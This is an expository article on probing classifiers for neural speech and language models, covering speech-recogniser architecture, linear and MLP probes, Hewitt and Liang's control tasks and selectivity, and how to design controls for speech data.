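# Probing classifiers for neural speech and language models: what they show, where they mislead, and the controls they need

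## Hidden states, probes and the claims first made for them

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that predicts some property of an input from the internal activity of a larger neural network. The researcher trains only the probe and leaves the larger network unchanged. The property might be the speaker's identity or the speech sound at a given moment in a recording, or the part of speech of each word in a sentence. A network's intermediate results are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and a probe is an easy way to test whether those numbers are related to categories that linguists or engineers recognise.

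Researchers have argued for about a decade over what a probe's score establishes. The argument began with models of text and later spread to work on speech recognisers, which turn recorded speech into text.

### From waveform to text

A digital recording is a sequence of air-pressure measurements. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, works on 30-second segments with 16,000 measurements per second, so each segment starts as 480,000 numbers. According to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), software then cuts the waveform into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds, one every 10 milliseconds, and computes how much energy each window has in each of 80 frequency bands. Nothing in this stage is learned. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) lists its operations as a Fourier transform, a bank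 of overlapping triangular filters spaced roughly as human hearing spaces pitches, and a logarithm. The result is a log-Mel spectrogram, a picture of the sound 3,000 columns wide and 80 rows high.

The neural network's first two layers are convolutional. They combine neighbouring columns, reducing the 3,000 columns to 1,500 frames, one for every 20 milliseconds. The encoder then passes the frames through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new vector for every frame. That vector is the frame's hidden state, or representation, at that layer. The smallest Whisper model has 4 encoder layers and vectors of 384 numbers. The large model has 32 layers and vectors of 1,280 numbers, which comes to about 61 million numbers across all layers for half a minute of speech. Each layer also mixes information across frames, so the vector for one frame may contain information about a word spoken seconds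 earlier or later.

The decoder produces the text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025) puts the whole system into two equations:

h = E(A)

p_i = P(y_i | y_<i, h, c)

A is the spectrogram, E is the encoder, and h is the encoder's final hidden states. The decoder assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token y_i, given the tokens already written (y_<i), the encoder's output and a short prompt c that specifies the language and the task. The decoder also has hidden states, one per token at each layer.

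This encoder-decoder design is one of several in use. Whisper is no longer the most accurate recogniser, but it remains a common building block. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), whose figures run to March 2026, found Whisper-based encoders in about a third of the open models it compared.

A recogniser can also work without a decoder. In connectionist temporal classification (CTC), an output layer gives every frame a probability for each character and for a special blank. Merging repeated characters and then deleting the blanks leaves the text, so the frame labels c, c, blank, a, a, t spell "cat". *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which presents Meta's recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, includes a CTC model with a single linear layer on top of a speech encoder. That layer has the same form as the simplest probe, but CTC training also changes the encoder, whereas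 training a probe does not.

The encoder in that system began as a self-supervised model, which learns from audio without transcripts. Meta's engineers used wav2vec 2.0, a method from 2020. It hides stretches of the audio from the upper layers of the network and trains them to pick out the missing piece from among 100 decoys taken from the same recording. If c_t is the network's output at a hidden frame t, and q_t is the correct piece in a simplified, discrete form, the quantity to minimise is

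−log [ exp(sim(c_t, q_t)) / Σ exp(sim(c_t, q)) ]

where sim is cosine similarity and the sum runs over the correct piece and the decoys. HuBERT, a close relative, predicts which cluster the hidden audio belongs to, as *ASR Error Detection via Audio-Transcript entailment* (2022) explains, after an automatic procedure has sorted the audio into clusters. Neither model outputs text until someone adds an output layer and trains it further on transcribed speech. The name "wav2vec 2.0" may therefore refer to a network before or after that step, and a probing result for one need not hold for the other.

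An audio-language model joins a speech encoder to a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Srivastav and colleagues distinguish these systems by their decoder, which could work as a text model on its own, while an ordinary decoder could not. Some are dedicated speech recognisers, but *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) notes that others, such as Gemma 4 and LFM3-Audio, are general assistants not built for transcription. Between the encoder and the language model there is usually an adapter, a small network that converts frames into vectors the language model can take as input. In *FastTurn* (2026), a system for detecting when a speaker has finished, the transcription experiments trained only the adapter. Replacing a simple two-layer adapter with a four-layer Transformer cut the word error rate on clean English speech from 14.09 to 5.56 per cent, although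 the encoder's hidden states were the same in both cases. A probe's accuracy likewise depends on the probe as well as on the hidden states it takes as input.

### What a probe is

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) gives the standard formal description. The original model f, trained on an original dataset D_O, maps an input x to an output ŷ, here audio to a transcript. At layer l it computes the hidden states f_l(x), which the probe g maps to ẑ, a prediction of the chosen property. Training and testing g requires a probing dataset D_P, which pairs each input with its correct property value z, and a performance measure, usually accuracy on held-out examples. Belinkov writes the result as PERF(g, f, D_O, D_P). It depends on the probe and both datasets as well as on f, though papers tend to report it as a fact about f alone.

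A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state h:

g(h) = softmax(W h + b)

W holds one row of weights per class, b one constant per class, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. With only two classes this reduces to σ(w · h + b), where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. An MLP probe (multi-layer perceptron) inserts at least one nonlinear layer:

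g(h) = softmax(W₂ φ(W₁ h + b₁) + b₂)

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A linear probe can separate two classes only with a flat boundary, but an MLP probe's boundary can bend. For example, a small MLP can detect whether two numbers in the hidden state have the same sign, which no linear probe can do reliably.

Linear and MLP probes also differ greatly in size. In *Discovering Phonetic Feature Event Patterns in Transformer Embeddings* (2023), Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen probed a wav2vec 2.0 model for voicing in English, the vibration of the vocal folds that distinguishes "z" from "s". Each frame had 768 numbers per layer, and their MLP probe had one hidden layer of 200 units, giving it 154,001 adjustable weights and constants. A linear probe for the same task would have 769.

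Probing a speech model also requires choosing between single frames and averages over longer stretches of sound. English and colleagues used TIMIT, a collection of 5.4 hours of read American English in which human annotators marked where each phone (an individual speech sound) begins and ends, so each frame can be labelled with the phone being spoken. For training, they averaged the hidden states within each phone, which gave 175,232 vectors. For testing, they used 258,040 single frames. Probing single frames preserves timing, but neighbouring frames resemble one another, so the test set contains far fewer than 258,040 independent observations. A frame at the border between two phones also gets a single label even though the sound is changing.

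For properties that belong to a whole recording, such as the speaker or the language, researchers usually average over all T frames of the utterance, h̄ = (1/T) Σ h_t, and give the probe that one vector. Averaging discards the order of the frames and dilutes anything brief. A 60-millisecond consonant fills three of the 1,500 frames in a full Whisper segment, or 0.2 per cent of the average. So a low score on an utterance average is poor evidence that the frames themselves lack the property.

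### A small example

Imagine a recogniser whose hidden states have only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. A researcher has trained a linear probe for voicing on a set of labelled frames, most of them voiced, and training has settled on the score s = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1. The probe predicts "voiced" when s is above zero. These are the ten test frames, with invented values:

| Frame | h₁ | h₂ | True label | Score s | Prediction |
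|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | voiced | 2.0 | voiced |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | voiced | 1.5 | voiced |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.0 | voiced | 2.0 | voiced |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | voiced | 0.5 | voiced |
| 5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | voiced | 3.5 | voiced |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | voiced | −1.0 | unvoiced (wrong) |
| 7 | 0.5 | 2.0 | unvoiced | −2.0 | unvoiced |
| 8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | unvoiced | −2.0 | unvoiced |
| 9 | 1.0 | 2.5 | unvoiced | −1.5 | unvoiced |
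| 10 | 1.5 | 1.0 | unvoiced | 1.0 | voiced (wrong) |

The probability of voicing is σ(2) = 0.88 for frame 1 and σ(−1) = 0.27 for frame 6, which the probe misclassifies. The probe gets eight of the ten frames right, an accuracy of 80 per cent. A cut-off on h₁ or h₂ alone gets at most seven right, so the probe is using a pattern across both numbers.

Whether 80 per cent accuracy is good depends on what a predictor could score without the hidden states. The majority baseline always answers with the most common class in the training data. Here that class is "voiced", which is correct 60 per cent of the time. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, treated the difference between accuracy and this baseline as the real gain, which in this example is 20 percentage points. The baseline can be very high. If only one frame in ten were nasal, always answering "not nasal" would be 90 per cent accurate,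 and a nasality probe with 91 per cent accuracy would be a gain of only one point.

### What a good score was taken to mean

Köhn was among the first to use classifiers in this way. He studied word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, and trained linear classifiers on them in seven languages to predict part of speech, case, gender, tense and similar properties. Such a classifier divides the space of vectors into one unbroken region per class. High accuracy therefore meant that most nouns, for example, lay in one region, and Köhn presented it as a finding about the layout of the space. The scores support this fairly modest claim.

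Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the word "probe" in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they compared their classifiers to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of linear probes for the content of the picture fell almost steadily, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last layer they probed. No layer can add information about the picture that its input lacked, but a layer can change the form of that information. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same image file as code. Both contain the same information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to run away. Their probes measured how easily a linear classifier could use the information in a layer.

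Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) made a bolder claim in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They trained small networks to solve spelled-out sums with brackets, such as "(five minus ((two minus three) plus seven))", and wanted to know which method the best network used. One method works out each bracket separately and stores the intermediate results; after the word "three" it should hold −1. Another keeps a running total for the whole expression, which at that point is 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. They trained linear probes to predict both series of values from the hidden states. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.95 for the running total and 0.52 for the bracket-by-bracket results. They concluded that the network roughly followed the running-total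 method, though the fit was poor for expressions whose brackets nest to the right.

Testing two rival hypotheses with the same kind of probe is a better design than reporting a single accuracy figure. Still, the probes show only that the running total can be predicted from the hidden states. They do not establish that the network works by keeping a running total, because the experiment did not alter the total inside the network to see whether the answer changed with it. Hupkes and colleagues chose linear probes for the hidden states partly because a more complex probe might infer features the network itself does not use.

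Belinkov collected other interpretations of probe scores from early papers. Some researchers used accuracy as a proxy for the quality of a representation. In 2018, Conneau and colleagues wrote that a successful probe for tense showed that the encoder was "storing readable tense information". Researchers also took low accuracy as a sign that the property was missing. Belinkov observed that early papers often used terms such as quality, readability and usability without defining them precisely, and largely assumed that a model uses what a probe finds.

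Researchers now claim less for probes than they first did. In their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probes as evidence that information is present and as a source of hypotheses. They consider it a misuse to conclude that the model relies on a property because a probe scores high, or that the property is absent because a probe scores low.

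### Three questions

Early interpretations of probing results conflated three questions that need different evidence: whether a property can be decoded from the hidden states, whether training put it there, and whether the model uses it.

A score above the majority baseline on new data is some evidence that a property can be decoded from the hidden states, but only by the kind of probe used. The probe is itself trained on labelled examples, and part of its success may come from this training. Later researchers therefore introduced control tasks that a probe can solve only by memorising.

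Much of what a probe finds may already have been in the input rather than learned in training. In voiced sounds, for example, the vibrating vocal folds leave a regular pattern in the waveform, and even an untrained network could pass some of that pattern to its higher layers. To credit training with the result, a researcher has to compare the trained network with something untrained.

Use is the hardest of the three to establish. The probe and the recogniser's later layers learn separately, so they may draw on different parts of the same hidden state. The later layers might not use what the probe picks up at all, even if it would help, as voicing helps an English recogniser to tell "zip" from "sip". The only direct test is to change the hidden states and see whether the transcript changes.

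## Control tasks and selectivity in language models

With enough weights and labelled examples, a probe can succeed at almost any task whose inputs it can tell apart. For example, if a network's hidden states contained only the identity of each word, a probe could still learn from its own training data that word 4,117 is usually a noun and word 903 usually a verb. It could then tag most of a new text correctly, even though the hidden states contained no grammatical information.

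Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how well a probe can memorise labels. They also trained the same kind of probe on a control task, which keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but gives each word an arbitrary label that the probe can only memorise. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compared them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

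### Building a control task

The main example is part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The control task relies on the difference between word types, the distinct words in a vocabulary, and word tokens, their individual occurrences. The sentence "the dog saw the cat" has five tokens and four types.

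For every word type v, the researcher draws one tag C(v) at random. Hewitt and Liang drew tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so common tags stayed common. Every token then takes the tag of its type, whatever the sentence around it:

f_control(x_1, ..., x_T) = (C(x_1), ..., C(x_T))

In the real task, "run" is a verb in "they run" and a noun in "a long run". In the control task it might be a preposition both times, while "walk" might be a plural noun. The researcher trains a fresh probe of the same form on the same hidden states, but with the new labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores on held-out text:

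selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The control labels are assigned at random, so the language model cannot have learned them. Its hidden states can at most identify the word at a given position, and the probe's own weights have to supply the label for that word. Because every token of a word type has the same label, a probe that has memorised the label can also score well on new text. Memorisation would not help on new text if the labels varied at random from token to token, as they do in the shuffled-label controls of some speech studies.

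Even a probe that memorises the label of every word type in the training text can make errors on the control task, because some words in the test text never occur in training. The ceiling on control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose type appeared in training, plus the share that can be guessed correctly from the rest. Suppose a test set has 10,000 tokens, of which 9,600 belong to types from the training set. The probe gets all 9,600 right. For the other 400 it can do no better than guess the most common label, and if that label covers 15 per cent of tokens, it gets about 60 right. The ceiling is therefore about 9,660 out of 10,000, or 96.6 per cent.

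The real task has no such ceiling, because a probe may tag an unfamiliar word correctly from its ending or its neighbours if the hidden state reflects them. If the perfect memoriser in this example reached 98 per cent accuracy on the real task, its selectivity would be 1.4 points. A small positive selectivity is therefore not evidence against memorisation.

### Results on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a widely studied language model from 2018. ELMo first computes a vector for each word from its spelling alone, then two layers compute hidden states that depend on the rest of the sentence. Most experiments used the first of these two layers. Hewitt and Liang trained the probes on 39,832 sentences, and the MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer.

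The second task was dependency-edge prediction, in which the probe picks each word's head, the word it attaches to, from all the words in the sentence. In "the dog barked", for example, "the" attaches to "dog" and "dog" to "barked". For the control task, Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A fixed random position would not work as a label because sentences differ in length. The counterpart of a linear probe for this task is a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words as h_jᵀ A h_i, where h_i and h_j are the words' hidden states and A is a matrix of weights.

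These are the results with the default settings, in per cent. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
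| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On part of speech, the linear probe and the one-layer MLP are almost equally accurate, at 97.2 and 97.3 per cent. The MLP, which has more than twenty times as many weights, is far better at memorising arbitrary tags, scoring 92.8 per cent on the control task against the linear probe's 71.2 per cent. The MLP could therefore have memorised tags in the real task too, which makes its part-of-speech accuracy weak evidence about ELMo. The control score does not prove that it did, since the two scores come from separately trained probes. The linear probe's part-of-speech accuracy is better evidence, though its control score shows that it can also memorise a good deal.

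The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. Hewitt and Liang trained ten of each and inspected their errors. The MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment", but they mislabeled singular proper names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plurals more often than the linear probes did. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP picks up "looks plural" and "is a proper name" separately and combines them itself, producing a distinction that ELMo may not represent. They did not test this further.

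The dependency results are harder to interpret. The one-layer MLP did slightly better on arbitrary rules than on English grammar. Its 3.3-point advantage over the bilinear probe could come from syntax that a bilinear function cannot extract, or from the probe learning the task itself. The selectivities of the two tasks are also not comparable, because a dependency control has only three rules to choose from. There is less to memorise for each word than with 45 tags, and a random guess at the rule is right a third of the time.

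### Making probes more selective

Hewitt and Liang compared five ways of limiting how much a probe can memorise, and shrinking the probe was the most reliable. With ten hidden units instead of 1,000, the one-layer MLP kept its accuracy on part of speech (97.2 per cent), while its control accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6 per cent and its selectivity rose to 16.6. A layer of ten units can pass on only ten numbers about each word, which is evidently enough to identify grammatical classes but makes it much harder to memorise an arbitrary label for every word in the vocabulary.

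Cutting the training set to a tenth or a hundredth of its size also raised selectivity on part-of-speech tagging, because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a long list of exceptions. But on dependency edges, the smaller training sets greatly reduced accuracy on the real task. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, worked better there, raising the one-layer MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2 while lowering accuracy by about two points.

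Dropout, the most popular method at the time, sets a random share of the numbers to zero at each training step. For part of speech, it made the MLPs slightly less selective, lowering selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1 with one layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 with two. Early stopping, which ends training after a fixed number of steps, had little effect on part of speech but improved the MLPs on dependency edges.

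Dropout did help the bilinear probe, raising its selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 and its accuracy from 89.0 to 90.4 per cent. (The paper's discussion gives 16.7 as the default value, but its table lists that figure under dropout.) The bilinear probe with weight decay, the setting Hewitt and Liang picked by hand, reached a selectivity of only 7.9. None of the methods worked over a broad range of settings, so a researcher who wants a selective MLP has to search for one, which was unnecessary for linear probes, and report the control score along with the result.

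Hewitt and Liang's most accurate dependency probes were MLPs, even after tuning, so they did not conclude that everyone should use linear probes. They took the result as a sign that some information about sentence structure is not available to a bilinear function, but the evidence for that is thin, because the best of these MLPs had a selectivity of only 3.0.

### Comparing layers

Researchers often probe every layer of a network and conclude that a property is "best represented" in the layer where accuracy is highest. Several earlier studies found that the first of ELMo's two contextual layers was better for part of speech than the second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2 per cent against 96.6, but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0.

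The second layer is more selective because accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2 per cent on the first layer to 65.2 per cent on the second. The first layer is closer to the input word vectors, so a word's identity is probably easier to recover from it. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, because most words usually have the same tag. The first-layer probe's slightly higher tagging accuracy may therefore come from recognising words, while the second-layer probe may rely more on what ELMo has computed from the context. MLP probes for part of speech showed the same pattern. On dependency edges, however, the bilinear probe was slightly more selective on the first layer (6.7 against 6.2), so the second layer was not more selective for every probe and task.

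Selectivity could raise this possibility but not settle it, because subtracting a control score does not measure how much information each layer contains beyond the word itself. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addressed the problem more directly by training two linear probes. One received ELMo's context-free word vector together with a layer's hidden state, and the other received the same word vector padded with zeros. The difference between their results measures the information, in bits, that the layer adds to the word vector.

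Without this conditioning, the first layer scored 0.20 bits and the second 0.16 on a set of 17 coarse tags. With it, they scored 0.22 and 0.20. On a finer set of English tags, the conditioned scores were 0.21 and 0.20. Word identity had exaggerated the gap between the layers, but the first layer remained slightly ahead. Conditioning changed the results more for RoBERTa, a later model with twelve contextual layers. An ordinary comparison with the input vectors suggested that part-of-speech information fades in its later layers. Hewitt and colleagues found that only the information already available at the input fades, and that the rest persists much deeper into the network.

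### Does the control measure the probe alone?

Control accuracy does not measure only the probe's capacity to memorise, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) showed this in *Probing via Prompting*. They compared a linear probe and an MLP with a probe that has no classifier on top of the hidden states. For this third probe, they trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens, placed before the text, that led GPT-2 itself to output the part of speech. GPT-2's own weights did not change. They then repeated the comparison on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights.

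| Model | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 | Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained GPT-2 | MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained GPT-2 | Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Random GPT-2 | Prompting | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Random GPT-2 | MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Random GPT-2 | Linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

Prompting is the worst of the three probes by selectivity on the trained model, but it looks like the best on the random model. There it barely beats the majority baseline (12.58 per cent), so it seems to learn very little by itself, while the MLP reaches 47.89 per cent. Li and colleagues traced the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that control accuracy depends only on the probe. If that were true, control accuracy should have stayed the same when they randomised GPT-2, but it fell for all three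 probes, from 74.48 to 7.66 per cent for prompting.

This objection is correct, and it limits what a researcher can do with selectivity. It also follows from Hewitt and Liang's own construction. To solve the control task, a probe has to recognise each word from its hidden state before it can output the memorised label. The random draw guarantees that the hidden states do not contain the labels, but words can still be easier to recognise from some sets of hidden states than from others. The comparison of ELMo's layers relied on this difference.

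Selectivity is most informative when the hidden states stay the same and only the probe changes. The linear probe and the MLP on ELMo's first layer had access to the same word identities, so the 21.6-point difference between their control-task scores reflects the probes. Between layers or models, a difference in selectivity may come from how they encode the property, word identity or both. With prompting, it is even unclear where the probe ends and the model begins, because the prefix works through all of GPT-2's layers and a trained GPT-2 may do much of the memorising.

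One proposed replacement for the control task, the control function, was introduced in 2020 and alters the hidden states instead of the labels. Belinkov reports, however, that later work found the two criteria almost equivalent in theory and in practice.

### Properties that do not belong to words

Control tasks were designed for properties of individual words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Another difficulty is that the control can be easier than the real task when a word's property depends mostly on context, because memorising one label per word type solves the control perfectly but works poorly on the real task.

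*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked two Pythia language models through training, using selectivity to measure what a probe could decode. Selectivity for the length of a word's dependency link and for the word's depth in the sentence structure was negative at every checkpoint. But it rose steadily, so the models were becoming more informative about both properties throughout training. The negative values mainly reflect how poorly a word's identity predicts these properties.

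The same experiments also produced the opposite distortion. For properties of short word sequences, the training and test sets had no sequences in common, so memorising did not help on the control task. The score here was R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. Subtracting a negative control score made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score, even though the control no longer measured memorisation.

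Some researchers leave the control out. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), on how language models count the letters in a word, argues that the worry about memorised word labels does not arise for its probes. It also argues that the probes are simple, since each is a single linear layer. Simplicity alone is a weak defence, because the linear probe on ELMo was simple too and still got 71.2 per cent of arbitrary labels right.

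### Recent uses

The original design remains useful for properties that fit it. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a part-of-speech control task for six languages and applied it to seven language models, using an MLP probe with 50 hidden units. For named entities and news topics, they compared the models with randomly initialised networks instead of building a control task. A name can span several words, so it is not obvious what its random label should attach to, and the topic of an article is not a property of words.

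Selectivity at the best layer ranged from about 31 to 43 points for isiXhosa, but only from −0.8 to 7.6 for Igbo. Aduah and Meyer attribute the low values for Igbo to the small share of related languages in the models' training data. That may be part of the explanation, but AfriBERTa, which was trained on Igbo, had the negative value, while XLM-R-base, which was not, reached 6.0. The ceiling on control-task accuracy could also matter. A language whose words take many forms has more test words that never occur in the probe's training data, which lowers control accuracy and raises selectivity regardless of what the model has learned. This makes comparisons between languages doubtful.

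Comparing models on the same language is safer because the words and random labels are the same. For isiXhosa, the large XLM-R model scored 38.2, and a version trained further on isiXhosa and three related languages scored 43.1. One would expect this gain if the extra training improved the hidden states.

Other researchers have used controls to guard against different problems. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) trained MLP probes to predict a language model's answers on twelve simple tasks, including naming an object's typical colour. The probes could output any word in the vocabulary, and a prediction counted as correct if the right word was among the top ten. On object colour, the probes scored between 0.82 and 0.88 in all six models. Without a control, this would look like strong evidence that the hidden states contain the colour.

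For the control, Nadaf gave each object a random colour and trained identical probes on these labels. The control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99, matching or beating the real probes in every model. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe that ranks all the colour words first will nearly always have the right one in its top ten, even if it ignores the object. Nadaf required a selectivity of at least 0.05, so he rejected all six results. By contrast, probes for an object's category scored 0.94 in one Gemma model, against 0.17 on the control.

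Unlike Hewitt and Liang's control, this one did not test memory for words. Nadaf tested every probe on objects it had never seen in training, so memorising colours could not help. The high control scores showed instead that the measure was too easy to be informative. The negative selectivities, between −0.05 and −0.10, mean little in themselves, because the test set held only 17 of the 85 objects, a fifth of the total, and gaps of that size amount to one or two objects.

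Nadaf goes further and concludes that none of the methods tried could recover an object's colour from the hidden states. The control does not support this, because almost any probe scores about 0.9, whether or not it has found the colour. Counting only the top-ranked word as correct would better separate the probes that have found it from those that have not.

Word types were also the wrong unit for *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026), which studied hidden states from chains of thought, the steps a language model writes out before its answer. Mehrafarin and Konstas copied single hidden states from these chains into runs where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded which ones led to the correct answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the hidden state, for 25 reasoning tasks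 and two models.

A probe could do well here by working out how far along the chain a state is, without finding anything about the solution, because early states lead to the right answer more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore tied their control labels to position. Their origin control gives all states at the same position one random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Their within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so each position keeps its success rate but the labels no longer depend on the question.

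Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is guessing. For LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.84, the origin control 0.62 and the within-position control 0.55. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the averages were 0.80, 0.60 and 0.53. Position is thus partly decodable, but it accounts for only a small part of the probes' performance. The exception was a task about judging causes, on which Qwen's probe scored 0.52, slightly below the origin control.

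These controls rule out only position as an explanation. Some questions may be easy enough that states from anywhere in their chains tend to lead to success. A probe that recognised easy questions would still beat both controls, because both remove the link between the question and the outcome.

### What high and low selectivity justify

Barez and colleagues take high selectivity to mean that a probe succeeds because the hidden states encode the property. They say low selectivity leaves open whether the probe has used the property or something spurious. They are right about low selectivity, but their interpretation of high selectivity is somewhat too strong.

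High selectivity justifies concluding that the probe did not reach its score by memorising arbitrary labels for the units used in the control (words, objects or positions). It does not rule out other shortcuts or show that the network acquired the property through training. When Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network, a linear probe for part of speech still had a selectivity of 20.6, not far below the 26.0 for ELMo's first trained layer. Like any other probe score, high selectivity is not evidence that the model uses the property.

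Low selectivity does not justify any conclusion about the hidden states, including that they lack the property. On the same layer of ELMo, selectivity for part of speech was 4.5 with one probe and 26.0 with another. A low value is a reason to try a smaller probe, or a control that fits the property better.

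## Control tasks for speech

Hewitt and Liang's control task works because the same words recur in the training and test text. Speech has no ready-made unit that repeats exactly. Two recordings of "dog" by the same person differ in pitch, timing and background noise, and no two frames have exactly the same hidden state. If individual frames were given random labels, memorising them during training would not help a probe label the test frames.

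Frames are also far from independent. In wav2vec 2.0, each frame covers 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 20, so neighbours share some of their sound. If a researcher puts a random 80 per cent of frames into the training set, a test frame has a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one immediate neighbour there. The probe has then trained on a frame very similar to the test frame, usually with the same label.

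Other labels belong to a whole utterance, or to everything one person says. In TIMIT, each speaker reads ten sentences and has one dialect region. If a speaker's sentences are divided between the training and test sets, a probe can identify the voice and output the region it learned for that voice. The speaker then recurs across the two sets, as a word does in text. A control task for speech therefore has to be designed around whatever recurs in the data, which depends on the property being probed and on how the data are split.

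### Shuffled labels are a different control

Many researchers who cite Hewitt and Liang use a simpler procedure. They shuffle the labels across individual examples, train a new probe and compare its score with that of the probe trained on the real labels. Hewitt and Liang distinguished this kind of shuffling from their own design.

A small invented example shows why the difference matters. The probe can only recognise which of four words a recording contains and answer with the label, A or B, most often paired with that word in training. It is trained on ten recordings of each word and tested on four more.

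| Word | Shuffled training labels | Probe's answer | Shuffled test labels | Correct | Fixed random label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ship | 6 A, 4 B | A | 2 A, 2 B | 2 of 4 | A | 4 of 4 |
| night | 3 A, 7 B | B | 1 A, 3 B | 3 of 4 | A | 4 of 4 |
| seven | 4 A, 6 B | B | 3 A, 1 B | 1 of 4 | B | 4 of 4 |
| water | 7 A, 3 B | A | 2 A, 2 B | 2 of 4 | B | 4 of 4 |

The probe gets 8 of 16 right with shuffled labels, which is chance, and all 16 when each word has a fixed label. A probe that could not recognise words would also score about 50 per cent on the shuffled labels, so shuffling labels does not distinguish a probe that memorises words perfectly from one that cannot memorise them.

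In *Knowing Before Answering*, Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) trained probes on language models to predict whether a set of documents was sufficient, insufficient or contradictory for answering a question. Across the thirteen models with a shuffled-label control, which ranged from 90 million to 32 billion parameters, accuracy with the real labels ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. Control accuracy stayed between 0.326 and 0.341, close to the 0.333 expected from guessing among three classes. Because the control scores hardly varied across such different models, they reflect little besides the number of classes.

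The two controls are easy to confuse. Even Barez and colleagues define a control task as random labels assigned to inputs, without requiring that each type keep its label. In *From Seeds to Semantics*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) used probes on an image generator's intermediate states to predict what it would draw. With permuted labels, the probes scored 10.03 per cent on ten classes, and the researchers concluded that memorisation did not explain the real results. That conclusion is reasonable because the probes were tested on new images. The permuted-label score does not support it, since the probes would have scored about 10 per cent even if they had memorised every training example.

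Confusing the controls also distorts selectivity. *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations* (2025) uses shuffled labels, divides the gap between real and control accuracy by the control accuracy, and treats high values, such as those above 0.5, as a sign of genuine linguistic patterns. Because the control is at chance, the accuracy needed to reach 0.5 depends on the number of classes. A probe needs 75 per cent with two balanced classes but only 15 per cent with ten. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), another study of text models, keeps the original design, which assigns one random class to each word form.

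Shuffled labels are still useful for finding faults in an experiment. If test examples are also in the training set, a large probe will predict their random labels correctly. If a researcher picks the best of many layers by test score, running the control at every layer shows how high the best score can get by chance.

Shuffling the labels of single frames, however, will miss leakage between neighbouring frames, because it gives the neighbours unrelated labels. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies small networks that track abstract sequences, uses a control better suited to speech. It shuffles whole label sequences between inputs, so each label keeps its place in the order. For speech, each recording could be given the frame labels of another recording, cut to the same length. Neighbouring frames would then usually share a label, and if they lay on opposite sides of the split, a flexible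 probe would score above chance, revealing the leak.

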